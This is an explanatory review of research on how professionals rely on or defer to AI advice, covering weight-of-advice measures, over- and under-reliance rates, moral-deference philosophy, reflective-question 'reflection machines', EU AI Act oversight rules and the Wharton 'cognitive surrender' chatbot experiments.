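# How AI advice and probing questions affect professional judgement

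## What over-reliance and deference are, and how they are measured

Many professionals now make decisions with advice from AI systems. Doctors see a program's reading of a scan, auditors compare a client's figures with a model's estimate, and lawyers put questions to large language models (LLMs), which are AI systems that are trained on text and respond in ordinary language. Psychologists, computer scientists and accounting researchers study when such advice improves decisions, and when people accept wrong advice (over-reliance) or reject correct advice (under-reliance). Much of their method comes from older research on how people use advice from other people.

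A valuation in an audit is a typical case. Ulla and Commerford (2023), in *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates*, asked 100 experienced auditors to lead the audit of a fictional oil and gas company. The company had recorded a $13.2 million loss in the value of a drilling technology patent. The audit firm's valuation system produced an even lower value for the patent, which would cut the company's earnings by another $10.5 million. Each auditor saw both estimates, along with forecasts of natural gas prices, and then proposed an adjustment. The average proposal ranged from $4.97 million to $6.73 million across the four versions of the case, or roughly half to two thirds of the adjustment implied by the system's estimate.

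These figures cannot show whether the auditors relied on the system too much or too little, because the patent has no known true value. The auditors also did not record their own estimates before seeing the system's, so the experiment cannot show how much the system changed any one auditor's estimate.

### The judge-adviser experiment

The standard way to measure how far advice moves people is the judge-adviser experiment, in which a participant (the "judge") makes a decision alone, receives advice, and then decides again. Ulla and Commerford used this design in a second experiment, with 145 people who held business degrees. Participants first valued the same patent themselves, then saw the system's estimate and could revise their own. The system's estimate was in fact always 20 per cent below the participant's, so that the gap was proportionally the same for everyone.

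In one variant, participants see the advice from the start, as the 100 auditors did. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers and found the two-step design in 20 and this variant in 4, with some papers using both.

The two-step design records a person's judgement before showing them the advice. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) point out that only this earlier judgement can separate influence from agreement. When a doctor and a program agree on a diagnosis, for example, the doctor may have followed the program or reached the same diagnosis independently. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) prefer to show the advice at once, because many real decisions include no independent human judgement before the AI's output arrives, and people who have already committed themselves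 may anchor on their first guess.

Asking people to judge first may also reduce the over-reliance being measured, since designers have proposed it as a remedy. It is a form of cognitive forcing, a design that makes users think before they can accept AI output. Ulla and Commerford suspect that their auditors may have been readier to use the system's figure because they had not committed to one of their own. Laboratory results from the two-step design may therefore understate how easily people adopt advice in an office where they see the machine's number before forming their own judgement.

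### Weight of advice

For numerical estimates, the usual measure is the weight of advice. It expresses how far a person moved towards the adviser as a share of the distance between them:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final} - \text{initial}}{\text{advice} - \text{initial}}$$

Suppose an auditor first values an asset at 200,000, the AI estimates 300,000, and the auditor settles on 280,000. The auditor moved 80,000 of the 100,000 between the two estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.8. A weight of 0 means that the auditor kept the original estimate, 0.5 that the auditor moved halfway, and 1 that the auditor adopted the AI's figure. Researchers usually count a move beyond the advice as 1 and a move away from it as 0. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* that scoring moves away as 0 biases the averages towards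 finding that people take advice.

Bailey and colleagues pooled 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice an average weight of 0.39. If judge and adviser are about equally good and err independently, a weight of 0.5 would serve the judge better, because averaging their estimates tends to cancel some of the error. People in these studies mostly relied too much on their own first guess. They gave more weight to advisers whom the experimenters described as competent (0.48) than to those who sounded poor (0.32).

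In Ulla and Commerford's second experiment, the average weights on advice were higher, between 0.62 and 0.75. The highest was among participants who faced uncertain gas prices and had read that the system could learn from new data. Participants had also read that their company approved of the system, and the task was uncertain. Either could have raised the averages, so it would be rash to conclude that people gave the advice more weight because it came from a machine. Bailey and colleagues found that advice from neutrally described advisers received a weight of 0.55 when estimates were subjective or uncertain, and 0.35 when they had an objective answer.

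An average weight can also hide what individuals do. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats this warning from the researchers Soll and Larrick. A mean of 0.5 may come from a group in which everyone weights the advice and their own estimate equally, or from one in which half the people ignore the advice and half copy it.

The bigger limitation is that the weight measures how much the advice influenced the judgement, not whether it made the judgement more accurate. In the example, the weight is 0.8 whatever the asset is really worth. If it is worth 290,000, the advice cut the auditor's error from 90,000 to 10,000. If it is worth 210,000, the advice raised the error from 10,000 to 70,000.

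### The two error rates

Many decisions have only a few possible answers, such as granting a loan or refusing it. Where researchers know the right one, each piece of advice ends in one of four ways:

| | Person accepts the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct acceptance | Under-reliance |
| **Advice is wrong** | Over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Stated in full, over-reliance is accepting AI output that is wrong, when checking or one's own judgement would have done better. Under-reliance is rejecting or altering AI output that is right. Each has its own error rate:

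- over-reliance rate = wrong advice accepted ÷ all wrong advice
- under-reliance rate = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice

Neither rate means much alone. Schoeffer and colleagues use the example of a system that is right on 7 decisions out of 10. A loan officer who accepts all ten of its recommendations makes 7 right decisions, with an over-reliance rate of 3 out of 3 and an under-reliance rate of 0 out of 7. A second officer, who accepts five of the right recommendations and one of the wrong ones and rejects the rest, also makes 7 right decisions, but with rates of 1 out of 3 and 2 out of 7. Joint accuracy, the share of final decisions that are right, is the same for both officers although they behave differently.

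The same thing happens with real data. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment on AI advice with and without explanations in ordinary language. Participants followed right advice 69.9 per cent of the time without explanations and 74.6 per cent with them. They corrected wrong advice only 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference well within chance. The combined score for appropriate reliance rose, but the explanations seem to have made people somewhat more willing to accept advice, right or wrong, and there was no sign that they helped them tell the difference.

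Over-reliance rates from different papers often can't be compared, because researchers count different cases. Raees and Papangelis count over-reliance when a person changes a correct first answer to a wrong one because of the AI, and they divide that count by all cases in which the person and the AI initially disagreed. Schemmer and colleagues also exclude cases of initial agreement, but they calculate two success rates, one for how often people who started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice and one for how often people who started with a correct answer kept it despite wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), a study of LLM advice on questions from the US law school admission test, counts following wrong advice as over-reliance even when the person's first answer was also wrong. The reasoning is that people who gain nothing from the advice would at least have learned something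 by working on the problem themselves.

### Appropriate reliance, automation bias and deference

Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as accepting AI output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, though *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) notes that the literature has not defined the term well. Because this definition depends on outcomes, it can count a good strategy as a failure. Suppose a system is right 99 times in 100, a person cannot detect its errors, and the person alone would do no better than a coin toss. Always following the system is the best policy, but under this definition the person relies on it inappropriately each time it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* therefore separates reliance judged by its outcome from reliance judged as a strategy. For the same reason, the definition of over-reliance includes the condition that checking or using one's own judgement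 would have done better. Experimenters often skip this condition and count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance.

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than other available evidence warrants. It can cause over-reliance, but either can occur without the other. An auditor with a strong automation bias makes no error when the system happens to be right, and a tired auditor may accept a wrong figure without thinking highly of the machine.

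The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, in which people discount advice from a computer more heavily than identical advice from a person. Commerford and Ulla, with two colleagues, had earlier found it among auditors in *Man Versus Machine* (2022). The auditors proposed smaller adjustments to a client's biased estimates when the contrary evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a human specialist, which looks like under-reliance.

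Deference means adopting a view because the adviser holds it, rather than because one has weighed the reasons for it. Suppose two auditors both move to the AI's figure of 300,000. The first does so because the firm's system produced it. The second opens the cash-flow model, compares the growth assumptions with the gas price forecasts, and decides that the client was too optimistic. Only the first has deferred, but both are right if the AI is right, and both are equally wrong if the forecasts behind its figure are plausible but mistaken.

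Some philosophers object to deference in moral matters, however good the adviser is. Researchers cannot detect deference by counting right and wrong answers. They instead have to give people the same recommendation with and without reasons and check whether the reasons change anything.

### Why reported trust is a poor substitute

Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so asking people how much they trust a system, though simpler, doesn't directly measure how much they rely on it. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 collected self-reports of some kind. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a bank client who distrusts the adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option. A client can also trust the adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation. Time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect whether people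 follow advice, so trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, as Schoeffer and colleagues put it.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a moderate correlation (0.425) between scores on a trust questionnaire and how often participants followed the AI's recommendation. The scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation. Participants who made more use of the underlying evidence reported less trust. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". A firm that tried to raise trust scores might well discourage such checking.

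Some trust scales also include direct questions about reliance. Ulla and Commerford averaged three items into their trust score, and in one of them participants were asked whether they believe the system over themselves when unsure. A correlation between such a score and the weight of advice arises partly because the score includes a question about reliance.

### Decisions without an agreed right answer

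The error rates can be calculated only when a decision has a right answer, and moral decisions often lack one that everybody accepts. Compliance work includes decisions that a rule may settle, such as whether an employee must declare a gift, and others that no rule settles, such as whether to report a friend for a lapse that the code of conduct does not mention.

One solution is to measure how far judgements shift towards the advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, analysed answers from 1,269 people on whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others. Some participants first read advice from ChatGPT in favour of sacrificing one life, and others read advice against it. Of those who read advice in favour, 70 per cent judged the push to be right, compared with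 27 per cent of those who read advice against it. The gap of 43 percentage points measures the advice's influence without assuming who was correct.

Krügel and colleagues also tested for deference by cutting the arguments from ChatGPT's reply and leaving only the recommendation. The figures were 77 and 23 per cent, so the advice lost none of its influence. This is what one would expect if people were deferring or, as the researchers suggest, taking an easy way out of a dilemma. The result is not conclusive, because some participants may have thought of the usual arguments themselves when they read the bare recommendation. Since nobody gave a first judgement, it is also impossible to identify the individuals who changed their minds.

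Another measure is consistency, which is whether a person judges like cases alike or gives the same answer when only the wording changes. A compliance officer who approves a gift in the morning and rejects an equivalent one in the afternoon has made a mistake by almost anyone's standards. But consistency is a weak test, because people can make the same mistake every time, and anyone who copies a consistent AI will score well.

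All of these measures are harder to apply to conversations with LLMs. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) observe in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that an LLM may argue for both options or decline to choose, and that a user may accept its argument but reject its recommendation. Influence can also build up over many turns, with no single moment of acceptance to record. They propose tracking how a user's position changes from turn to turn. For personal or ethical questions, they propose looking at the decision's outcomes, such as whether the person achieved what they wanted, weeks later if necessary.

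### Four forms of AI help

How well these measures work also depends on what the AI provides. It may give only an answer, such as the figure of 300,000 in the auditor's case, or an answer with reasons, for instance that the client's growth rates exceed what the gas price forecasts support. It may ask a reflective (or probing) question, which is meant to make users examine their own reasoning, for example "Which of your assumptions would you find hardest to defend to a colleague?" Or it may ask a clarifying question to find out what the user wants before it answers, for example "Do you need the value at year end or at the date of purchase?"

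An AI that asks a clarifying question still gives an answer afterwards, and the auditor can over-rely on that answer as on any other. A reflective question gives the auditor no advice to accept or reject, so there is no advice figure to put into the formula. Researchers who compare reflective questions with answers therefore have to judge the final decisions, by accuracy where a right answer exists and by something like consistency where it does not. They also need a baseline group that worked without any help. The forms can overlap, since most auditors would hear a question like "Have you noticed that the client's growth rate is twice the forecast?" as advice.

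## Why AI advice might displace judgement and questions might restore it

Checking advice takes effort, and most of the advice from a good system is right. Suppose an auditor needs ten minutes to check a figure from the firm's valuation system, and one figure in 50 is wrong. The auditor will spend more than eight hours, on average, to catch each error, and hardly anyone keeps that up for long.

### Rules of thumb about when to trust the machine

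The theory rests on the dual-process account of thinking, in which psychologists distinguish fast, habitual thought (System 1) from slow, effortful analysis (System 2). Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos applied it to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). In their view, people rarely analyse each recommendation and instead form a rule of thumb about when to trust the system. For instance, they may decide that it is good with chest scans and then stop reading each scan closely. Some researchers use the term "cognitive surrender" for the extreme case, in which a person adopts the AI's answer with hardly any scrutiny.

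Developers of explainable AI, which shows users what drove a recommendation, expect a doctor to check those reasons against the patient's case. But a doctor who works from a rule of thumb may take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, which would explain why explanations often disappoint. Fischer, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2025), in *Questions*, cite several studies in which explanations made people more willing to accept a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. They add that numerical explanations can give even experts a false sense of objectivity.

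Following a rule of thumb can be sensible, though, when a system is rarely wrong and its errors are hard to spot. Perhaps people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit, and skip the checks that aren't worth it. The remedy depends on whether they skip checks for this reason or out of habit. An auditor who weighs the effort will check more if a check takes only two minutes, or if a mistake would have worse consequences. An auditor who acts out of habit may not notice that today's figure needs checking, and so needs an interruption. Designers of cognitive forcing assume that people skip checks out of habit.

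### Deferring to an adviser and responding to reasons

Philosophers approach the same behaviour by asking why a person believes the advice. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) distinguishes deferring to an adviser from responding to a reason. People defer when a prominent physicist tells them that there are more than four phases of matter and they believe it without checking, because the physicist seems to know. Someone about to buy an expensive mountain bike responds to a reason when a friend with no special knowledge of bikes points out that the ride to work is five flat, paved miles, and the buyer sees that the friend is right. The buyer would have done so even if the friend were a fool. The two can combine, as when the buyer is swayed partly by the argument and partly by respect for the friend.

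Deference can result from careful System 2 thinking. A doctor might spend a week studying a program's error record, conclude that the program reads scans better than any colleague, and follow it from then on.

Few people object to deference about facts. In *Cognitivism about Moral Judgement*, Hills (2015) imagines a knowledgeable speaker saying how many millions a 1 per cent rise in sales tax would bring in. The listener can check the speaker's credentials and believe the figure. If the same speaker says the rise would be morally wrong, Hills thinks the listener should ask why, and then accept or reject the explanation. Her best-known example, from *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), is Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat, realises that it raises moral issues, and accepts that it is wrong because a reliable friend tells her so. Sliwa, in *Changing Minds and Hearts*, reports that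 many philosophers find Eleanor's deference troubling, though they would not mind if she deferred about the tax code.

Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app called Google Morals that answers moral questions the way Google Maps gives directions. Howell thinks something would be amiss with people who simply deferred to the app, even if everyone knew it was reliable.

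### What a person who defers may lack

For Hills, the missing thing is moral understanding. In *Moral Testimony* (2013) she describes it as a set of six abilities. A person who understands why an act is wrong can:

- follow someone else's explanation of why it is wrong
- explain it in their own words
- work out the verdict from the reasons
- work out the reasons from the verdict
- work out the verdict in a similar but not identical case
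- give the reasons in such a case

An employee asks an AI system whether to accept football tickets from a supplier, and it answers only "no". The employee now knows not to take the tickets, but may have no idea what to do when a former supplier offers dinner the next month. A fuller answer would help, but Hills compares the ability to judge new cases to know-how, which people acquire through practice and seldom from being told.

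Hills also thinks that understanding affects how much credit people deserve. She borrows Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest. A third shopkeeper, who gives correct change only because someone said it was right, also does the right thing and may have good motives. But this shopkeeper is not responding to the reasons that make it right, so Hills thinks the action has no moral worth.

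Howell agrees that understanding matters but doubts that it is all that matters. He imagines Urkel, who has mastered ethical theory and can derive and defend any conclusion, but who has no moral intuitions and so must look up whether causing unnecessary pain is bad. Urkel seems able to explain his verdicts but still seems deficient. Howell also imagines Ursula, who reliably does the right thing and feels appropriately about it but is poor at giving reasons, and he finds her admirable. His own explanation concerns character. A moral belief taken from an adviser comes without the feelings and motives that normally accompany a moral view. It may also be disconnected from the person's other beliefs, so that the person misses conflicts among their beliefs and judges other people erratically. Over time this can hold back the growth of virtue.

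Hills replies that intuition has the same weaknesses. People can "just see" that helping the needy is right and not care much, or hold an intuition about stem cell research that connects with nothing else they believe. She adds that trusting a reliable adviser could be a first step towards an integrated view. Her reply seems right but limited. Howell has described a risk of deference, and how often it happens is a question for psychologists.

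### The case for deferring

Enoch (2014), in *A defense of moral deference*, argues that people ought to minimise their risk of doing wrong when other things are equal, and that this sometimes means following someone with better judgement. Suppose the employee judges 80 per cent of gift cases correctly and the AI judges 95 per cent correctly. An employee who insists on deciding alone runs four times the risk of acting wrongly, and other people may bear the consequences. Enoch concludes that deference is sometimes morally required, and even admirable. He attributes the remaining unease about deference to the emotions that usually go with moral judgements.

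The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Hills accepts that some people should do as they are told. She cites Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to opposing sexism but poor at recognising it. Jones thinks he should have believed the women who pointed it out to him. Howell allows that it might almost always be right to defer when the drawbacks of working the answer out alone are too great. His objection is that the person would have been better off reaching the same belief without deferring. Someone who accepts both Enoch's argument and Howell's can therefore follow the AI's advice and still regret having needed to.

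It is harder to say whether anyone can know that an AI is reliable about morality. To confirm that an adviser's past verdicts were right, it seems one must already be able to tell right from wrong in such cases. Howell answers that people can test an adviser on cases they judge well and then defer on others, and that they rely on scientists whose work they cannot assess. Landes and colleagues think that deferring to an LLM is particularly inappropriate because it produces text from statistical patterns in language, with no concern for truth. That argument is weaker than it sounds, since thermometers have no concern for truth either, yet people reasonably rely on them because they are accurate. A good record on gift cases would justify deferring to an LLM on them, and a company could compile that record if its experts agreed on the answers.

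How much of this applies to compliance work depends on what people ask. Howell sees no problem with deferring about facts, some problem with deferring about how one's own values apply to a case, and the most serious problem with deferring about basic values. An employee who asks whether the gift limit includes travel costs is asking something close to a factual question, like one about the tax code. One who asks how the company's commitment to fairness bears on a redundancy wants help applying values they already accept. Few employees need to ask an AI about basic values, such as whether bribery is wrong.

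Professionals face a further objection, because other people hire them for their judgement. Howell imagines a surgeon who arrives at an operation with a medical textbook and says that, even if they used it flawlessly, they would not seem much of a surgeon. He says the same of a doctor who must constantly enter symptoms into a computer, because patients don't go to doctors for their skill at looking things up. Patients might disagree if the computer gave them better results, but they would still need somebody who could tell when it was wrong.

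### The loss of practical wisdom

Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues raise a similar worry about managers in *A Process Model of Managerial Phronesis in the Age of Generative AI*, which the University of Bath summarises in *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026). *Phronesis* is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom, the ability to judge what a particular situation calls for. Managers build it through experience, reflection and dealing with people. The researchers argue that managers who hand problems to an LLM may stop asking questions and seeking other perspectives, and so miss the experience that builds practical wisdom. The result would be a form of deskilling, which means losing the ability to do a task unaided after a period of doing it with AI. The researchers expect this mostly where managers work under intense time pressure.

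The researchers also describe the opposite process, in which managers use an LLM to challenge their assumptions and test their reasoning. They think this is most likely when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. AI systems often explain their answers poorly, so a manager who must account for a decision has to fill the gaps themselves. But an LLM will produce a fluent justification whenever someone requests one, and a busy manager may never notice a gap. The paper is theoretical and does not estimate how many managers are losing their judgement.

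### Systems that ask

If people stop thinking once they have an answer, an obvious remedy is to ask them questions instead of giving them the answer. The best-known proposal of this kind for ethics is Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers's *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020). Other philosophers had suggested that AI might take over moral decisions, or advise users based on values they had entered beforehand. Lara and Deckers wanted a conversation partner that would ask users for their reasons, help them clarify their concepts, and point out factual errors and faulty logic. Users would reach their own conclusions and practise the abilities that, in Hills's terms, make up understanding.

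Haselager, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2023) brought the idea to medicine in *Reflection Machines*. A reflection machine is a second system that works alongside the one giving recommendations and asks the doctor about the planned decision. The researchers illustrate it with a 40-year-old man who has had low back pain for over a year. Physiotherapy has failed, and he takes morphine, cannot work and feels depressed. The pain spreads to both legs after he walks 500 metres and fades with rest. He tends to lean forward, and walking downhill is worse than uphill.

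A decision tool that compares patients' questionnaires with the outcomes of earlier patients put one man's benefit from surgery at 28 per cent, so his surgeon sent him to a programme of physical and psychological therapy. He became more positive, but the pain persisted. A physiotherapist on the programme thought of spinal stenosis, a narrowing of the spinal canal. A scan confirmed it, surgeons operated, and after three months he had no symptoms.

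Haselager and colleagues suggest that a reflection machine could have prompted the surgeon to think of stenosis at the start. To find its questions, the machine would look for three things:

- the weakest evidence for the decision that the doctor has accepted
- the strongest evidence for the alternative
- missing evidence, such as a test nobody has done, that could have changed the recommendation

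The story also shows how hard this would be. The physiotherapist contributed a diagnosis, and a general question about other possible causes might have left the surgeon's plan unchanged. A machine that could single out the leg pain as evidence for stenosis could also have recommended a scan. Haselager and colleagues concede that, ideally, the decision tool would have suggested surgery. The better argument for asking is that a question is useful at a lower level of certainty than a recommendation. A system that is only 20 per cent sure of stenosis should not recommend an operation, but it has good grounds to ask about the legs.

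### Ten kinds of question

Fischer, Haselager and colleagues identified ten types of such questions by combining a classification of Socratic questions from education with a list of questions that users commonly ask about AI systems. The table applies each type to the case of the man with back pain. Several of its questions are adapted from the researchers' own examples.

| What the question examines | Example for the patient with back pain |
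|---|---|
| Case information | How do you think he understood the questionnaire? |
| Relevance of the data | Is his depression a cause of the pain or a result of it? |
| The dataset behind the tool | Did the earlier patients include enough people with leg pain like his? |
| Whether the recommendation follows | Which findings support the therapy programme, and which count against it? |
| Alternatives | What else could cause leg pain that fades with rest? |
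| The doctor's own assumptions | What are you taking for granted about the source of the pain? |
| The preferences of those affected | How does he feel about having an operation? |
| Consequences | What will he lose if the programme fails and the cause is physical? |
| What would make another outcome possible | What could he or you change to make surgery more likely to help? |
| The tool's behaviour | Would it give the same advice if he were five years older? |

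The example questions differ in how much they suggest an answer. The question about the doctor's assumptions could apply to any doctor and any patient, but the question about leg pain points towards a diagnosis, so it gives the surgeon something close to advice.

Fischer and colleagues recommend open questions, because a doctor can treat a yes-or-no question as a box to tick. Yet several of their own sample questions are yes-or-no, such as whether the model is up to date. They also advise designers not to use LLMs to write the questions for now, because the output might be irrelevant or unreliable and a chatbot's human manner might encourage over-reliance. Better models are less likely to write irrelevant questions, but their manner may well encourage more over-reliance.

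The published version, *A Taxonomy of Questions for Critical Reflection in Machine-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), adds feedback from brief discussions with two medical and three educational researchers. Such feedback can help improve the questions, but it cannot show that doctors who answer them make better decisions.

### Why questions might fail

People who want a particular answer can use a question to argue themselves into it. Ziva Kunda argued in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990) that people tend to reach the conclusions they want, as long as they can construct a justification that seems reasonable. Suppose the employee who would love to see the football match is asked, "How would you explain this to a colleague?" The employee might reply that the match is a chance to build the relationship, and that the last manager always went. The question would then have prompted the employee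 to justify what they already wanted to do. A flat rule against gifts would leave less room for this, so questions may do the most harm in grey areas, where their advocates most want to use them. Many companies already take this risk with contemplation questions, which are fixed questions in a code of conduct that employees are supposed to ask themselves before acting.

Alastair, a trained ethicist in Howell's essay, resembles this employee. He can defend his views against every objection, but he is wrong because of one subtle mistake. More questions would give him more practice at defending that mistake.

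Questions can also steer people towards a particular answer. Fischer and colleagues contrast "Can you check for symptom *x*?", which they find imposing, with "Have you checked for other symptoms?" A machine that always looks for evidence against the planned decision pushes against good decisions as well as bad ones. Suppose a doctor with a decision tool chooses between two options in each of 100 cases and gets 80 right. If the tool's questions lead the doctor to correct half of the 20 mistakes, they add 10 right decisions. But if they also lead the doctor to abandon one in eight of the 80 right decisions, they remove 10, and the doctor still gets 80 right despite the extra thought.

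Questions help only people who know enough to answer them. The surgeon in the back-pain case presumably knew about stenosis but did not think of it. Haselager and colleagues expect many of the non-surgical consultations to move to physician assistants with limited knowledge of when surgery is appropriate. A physician assistant who does not know the alternatives may be unable to answer a question about them, and a direct recommendation to order a scan would serve the patient better.

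Fischer and colleagues acknowledge that questions interrupt work and that designers must not ask too many, but they think the delay is justified when a decision can change someone's life. Even then, the benefit of the questions may wear off. A doctor who is asked the same ten questions about every patient will probably develop a rule of thumb for answering them, and the dual-process account gives no reason to expect otherwise.

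Finally, a reflection machine may make it less clear who is responsible for a decision. If a doctor changes a correct decision after a misleading question from the machine, its designers have contributed to any resulting harm, even though they recommended nothing. Haselager and colleagues recognise this danger and want the machine to stay simple enough for its users to understand.

### What European law asks of human overseers

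Haselager and colleagues present the reflection machine partly as a way to meet European legal requirements. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, governs human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must supply these systems in a way that lets overseers understand the systems' capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse it. Providers must also enable overseers to keep in mind that people can come to trust the output automatically or too much, which the Act calls automation bias.

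Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because if the dual-process account is correct, a person can know all about the bias and still act out of habit. Haselager and colleagues object that the Act does not explicitly consider the psychology of decision-making, and that overseers may end up approving decisions without genuine reflection. Article 14 does not mention reflective questions, but a provider could use them as one way to comply.

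The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses the Act lists, including hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. A chatbot that answers employees' questions about gifts would probably fall into neither group.

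### What experiments can test

The theories lead to different predictions that researchers can test. If people follow a rule of thumb, their acceptance of advice should depend on the system's general reputation and hardly at all on the quality of each piece of advice. Interrupting them should then reduce over-reliance, while raising the stakes alone should have little effect. If people are trying to save effort, raising the stakes or making advice easier to check should be enough to reduce over-reliance.

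Landes and colleagues propose two signs that people are deferring to an adviser. They find advice more persuasive when they think highly of the adviser, and a bare recommendation moves them as much as one with good reasons. Krügel and colleagues' trolley experiment fits the second sign, since ChatGPT's advice was no less influential without its arguments. The first sign is harder to interpret, because a sensible person would also give more weight to a better adviser.

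Hills's list of abilities suggests a test of understanding. Researchers could have an AI give some people verdicts and help others to reason, then take the AI away and present a similar but not identical case. The people who received verdicts should do worse. Lindebaum and colleagues' theory implies that the damage builds up with experience, more under time pressure and less among managers who must justify their decisions. Testing that would take months and need a comparison group that worked without AI.

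Advocates of reflective questions should expect over-reliance to fall without a matching rise in under-reliance, so researchers need to report both rates. They also need to compare each question with a plain statement of the same content. If telling the surgeon that the man's leg pain fades with rest works as well as asking what could explain it, the benefit comes from the information rather than the question form. Sceptics would expect decisions to shift towards whichever answer the wording favours, and confidence to rise without accuracy. They would also expect questions to help least when people stand to gain from one of the answers. Testing this would require participants with a real stake in the answer, like the employee with the football tickets who wants to go to the match.

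## Experiments on AI advice in reasoning tasks

Researchers can test whether people check an AI's answers by secretly making some of the answers wrong. Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School did this with a chatbot and a set of trick questions. Their paper, *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), reports three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. They preregistered each experiment, recording their hypotheses and planned analyses before collecting the data.

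### A chatbot with planted errors

Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has an obvious but wrong answer. In the best-known question from the original test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first experiment, 121 people in a university laboratory worked alone and 238 had access to a chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-4o, inside the questionnaire, which they could use as much as they liked or ignore. For each question, hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the correct answer or the obvious wrong one, with a short, confident justification.

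People who worked alone got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. Those with access to the chatbot got 71.0 per cent right when its answer was correct and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. These figures cover every question, including the many for which participants never opened the chat.

On average, people with a chatbot that was wrong about half the time scored around 51 per cent, slightly better than people without one. The planted error was the mistake that many people would have made anyway, so wrong advice could lower scores less than correct advice could raise them. Confidence rose by more than accuracy did. On a scale from 0 to 100, people with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77.0 on average, compared with 65.3 for people without it. Those who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident.

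### Why press reports give different figures

Reports of these experiments differ on how often people followed the wrong answers. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw puts the figure at over 80 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, gives 80 per cent, and Orland (2026), in *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking*, gives 73.2 per cent.

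The higher figures come from the first experiment, in which people followed the chatbot 79.8 per cent of the time when they had opened the chat and its answer was wrong. The 73.2 per cent is the same measure pooled over all three experiments, including participants who had little time or were paid for accuracy. Both percentages cover only questions on which people opened the chat. Shaw states this condition in a comment to Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*. In the first experiment, people opened the chat on only 52.8 per cent of the questions for which it had a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42 per cent of those questions.

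Even 42 per cent overstates the chatbot's influence. Participants did not answer before opening the chat, so the figure includes some who would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8 to 31.5 per cent, or about one question in seven, is a better measure of the harm.

Participants showed some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, rejecting 20.2 per cent of the wrong answers they saw and 7.3 per cent of the right ones. Those who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence (solving unfamiliar problems) were less likely to.

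### Surrender and handing over a subtask

Shaw and Nave coined the term "cognitive surrender" for this unexamined acceptance, in which people treat the AI's judgement as their own. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a subtask but stays in charge of the reasoning. Nave gives the calculator as an example of offloading in Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026). An auditor who adds up figures with a calculator has offloaded the arithmetic, whereas one who asks a chatbot whether the client's valuation is reasonable, and passes on its reply without examining it, has surrendered the judgement.

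The distinction between surrender and offloading is clear in principle, but the experiments measure it only roughly. When a participant consulted the chatbot and it gave a wrong answer, Shaw and Nave counted following that answer as surrender and replacing it with the right one as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73.2 per cent of these cases were surrender and 19.7 per cent were offloading. In the other 7.1 per cent, participants rejected the chatbot's answer but still got the question wrong.

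This scoring method infers how participants thought from the answers they gave. It counts them as having surrendered even if they worked through the chatbot's argument carefully and missed the flaw, and as having offloaded even if they glanced at the chat, ignored it and solved the puzzle alone. It also cannot classify anyone who followed a correct answer from the chatbot. The 73.2 per cent figure is therefore better read as the rate of over-reliance among participants who consulted the chatbot than as the share who stopped thinking.

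### Time pressure, money and feedback

In the second experiment, 485 people could use the chatbot on every question except one, which was placed at random. About half of them had only 30 seconds per question. This time limit cut accuracy on the question without AI from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who opened the chat at least twice, the limit cut accuracy from 80.0 to 71.3 per cent when the advice was right, and from 20.4 to 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. People who got right advice under the time limit were therefore still far more accurate than people who answered without AI or a time limit.

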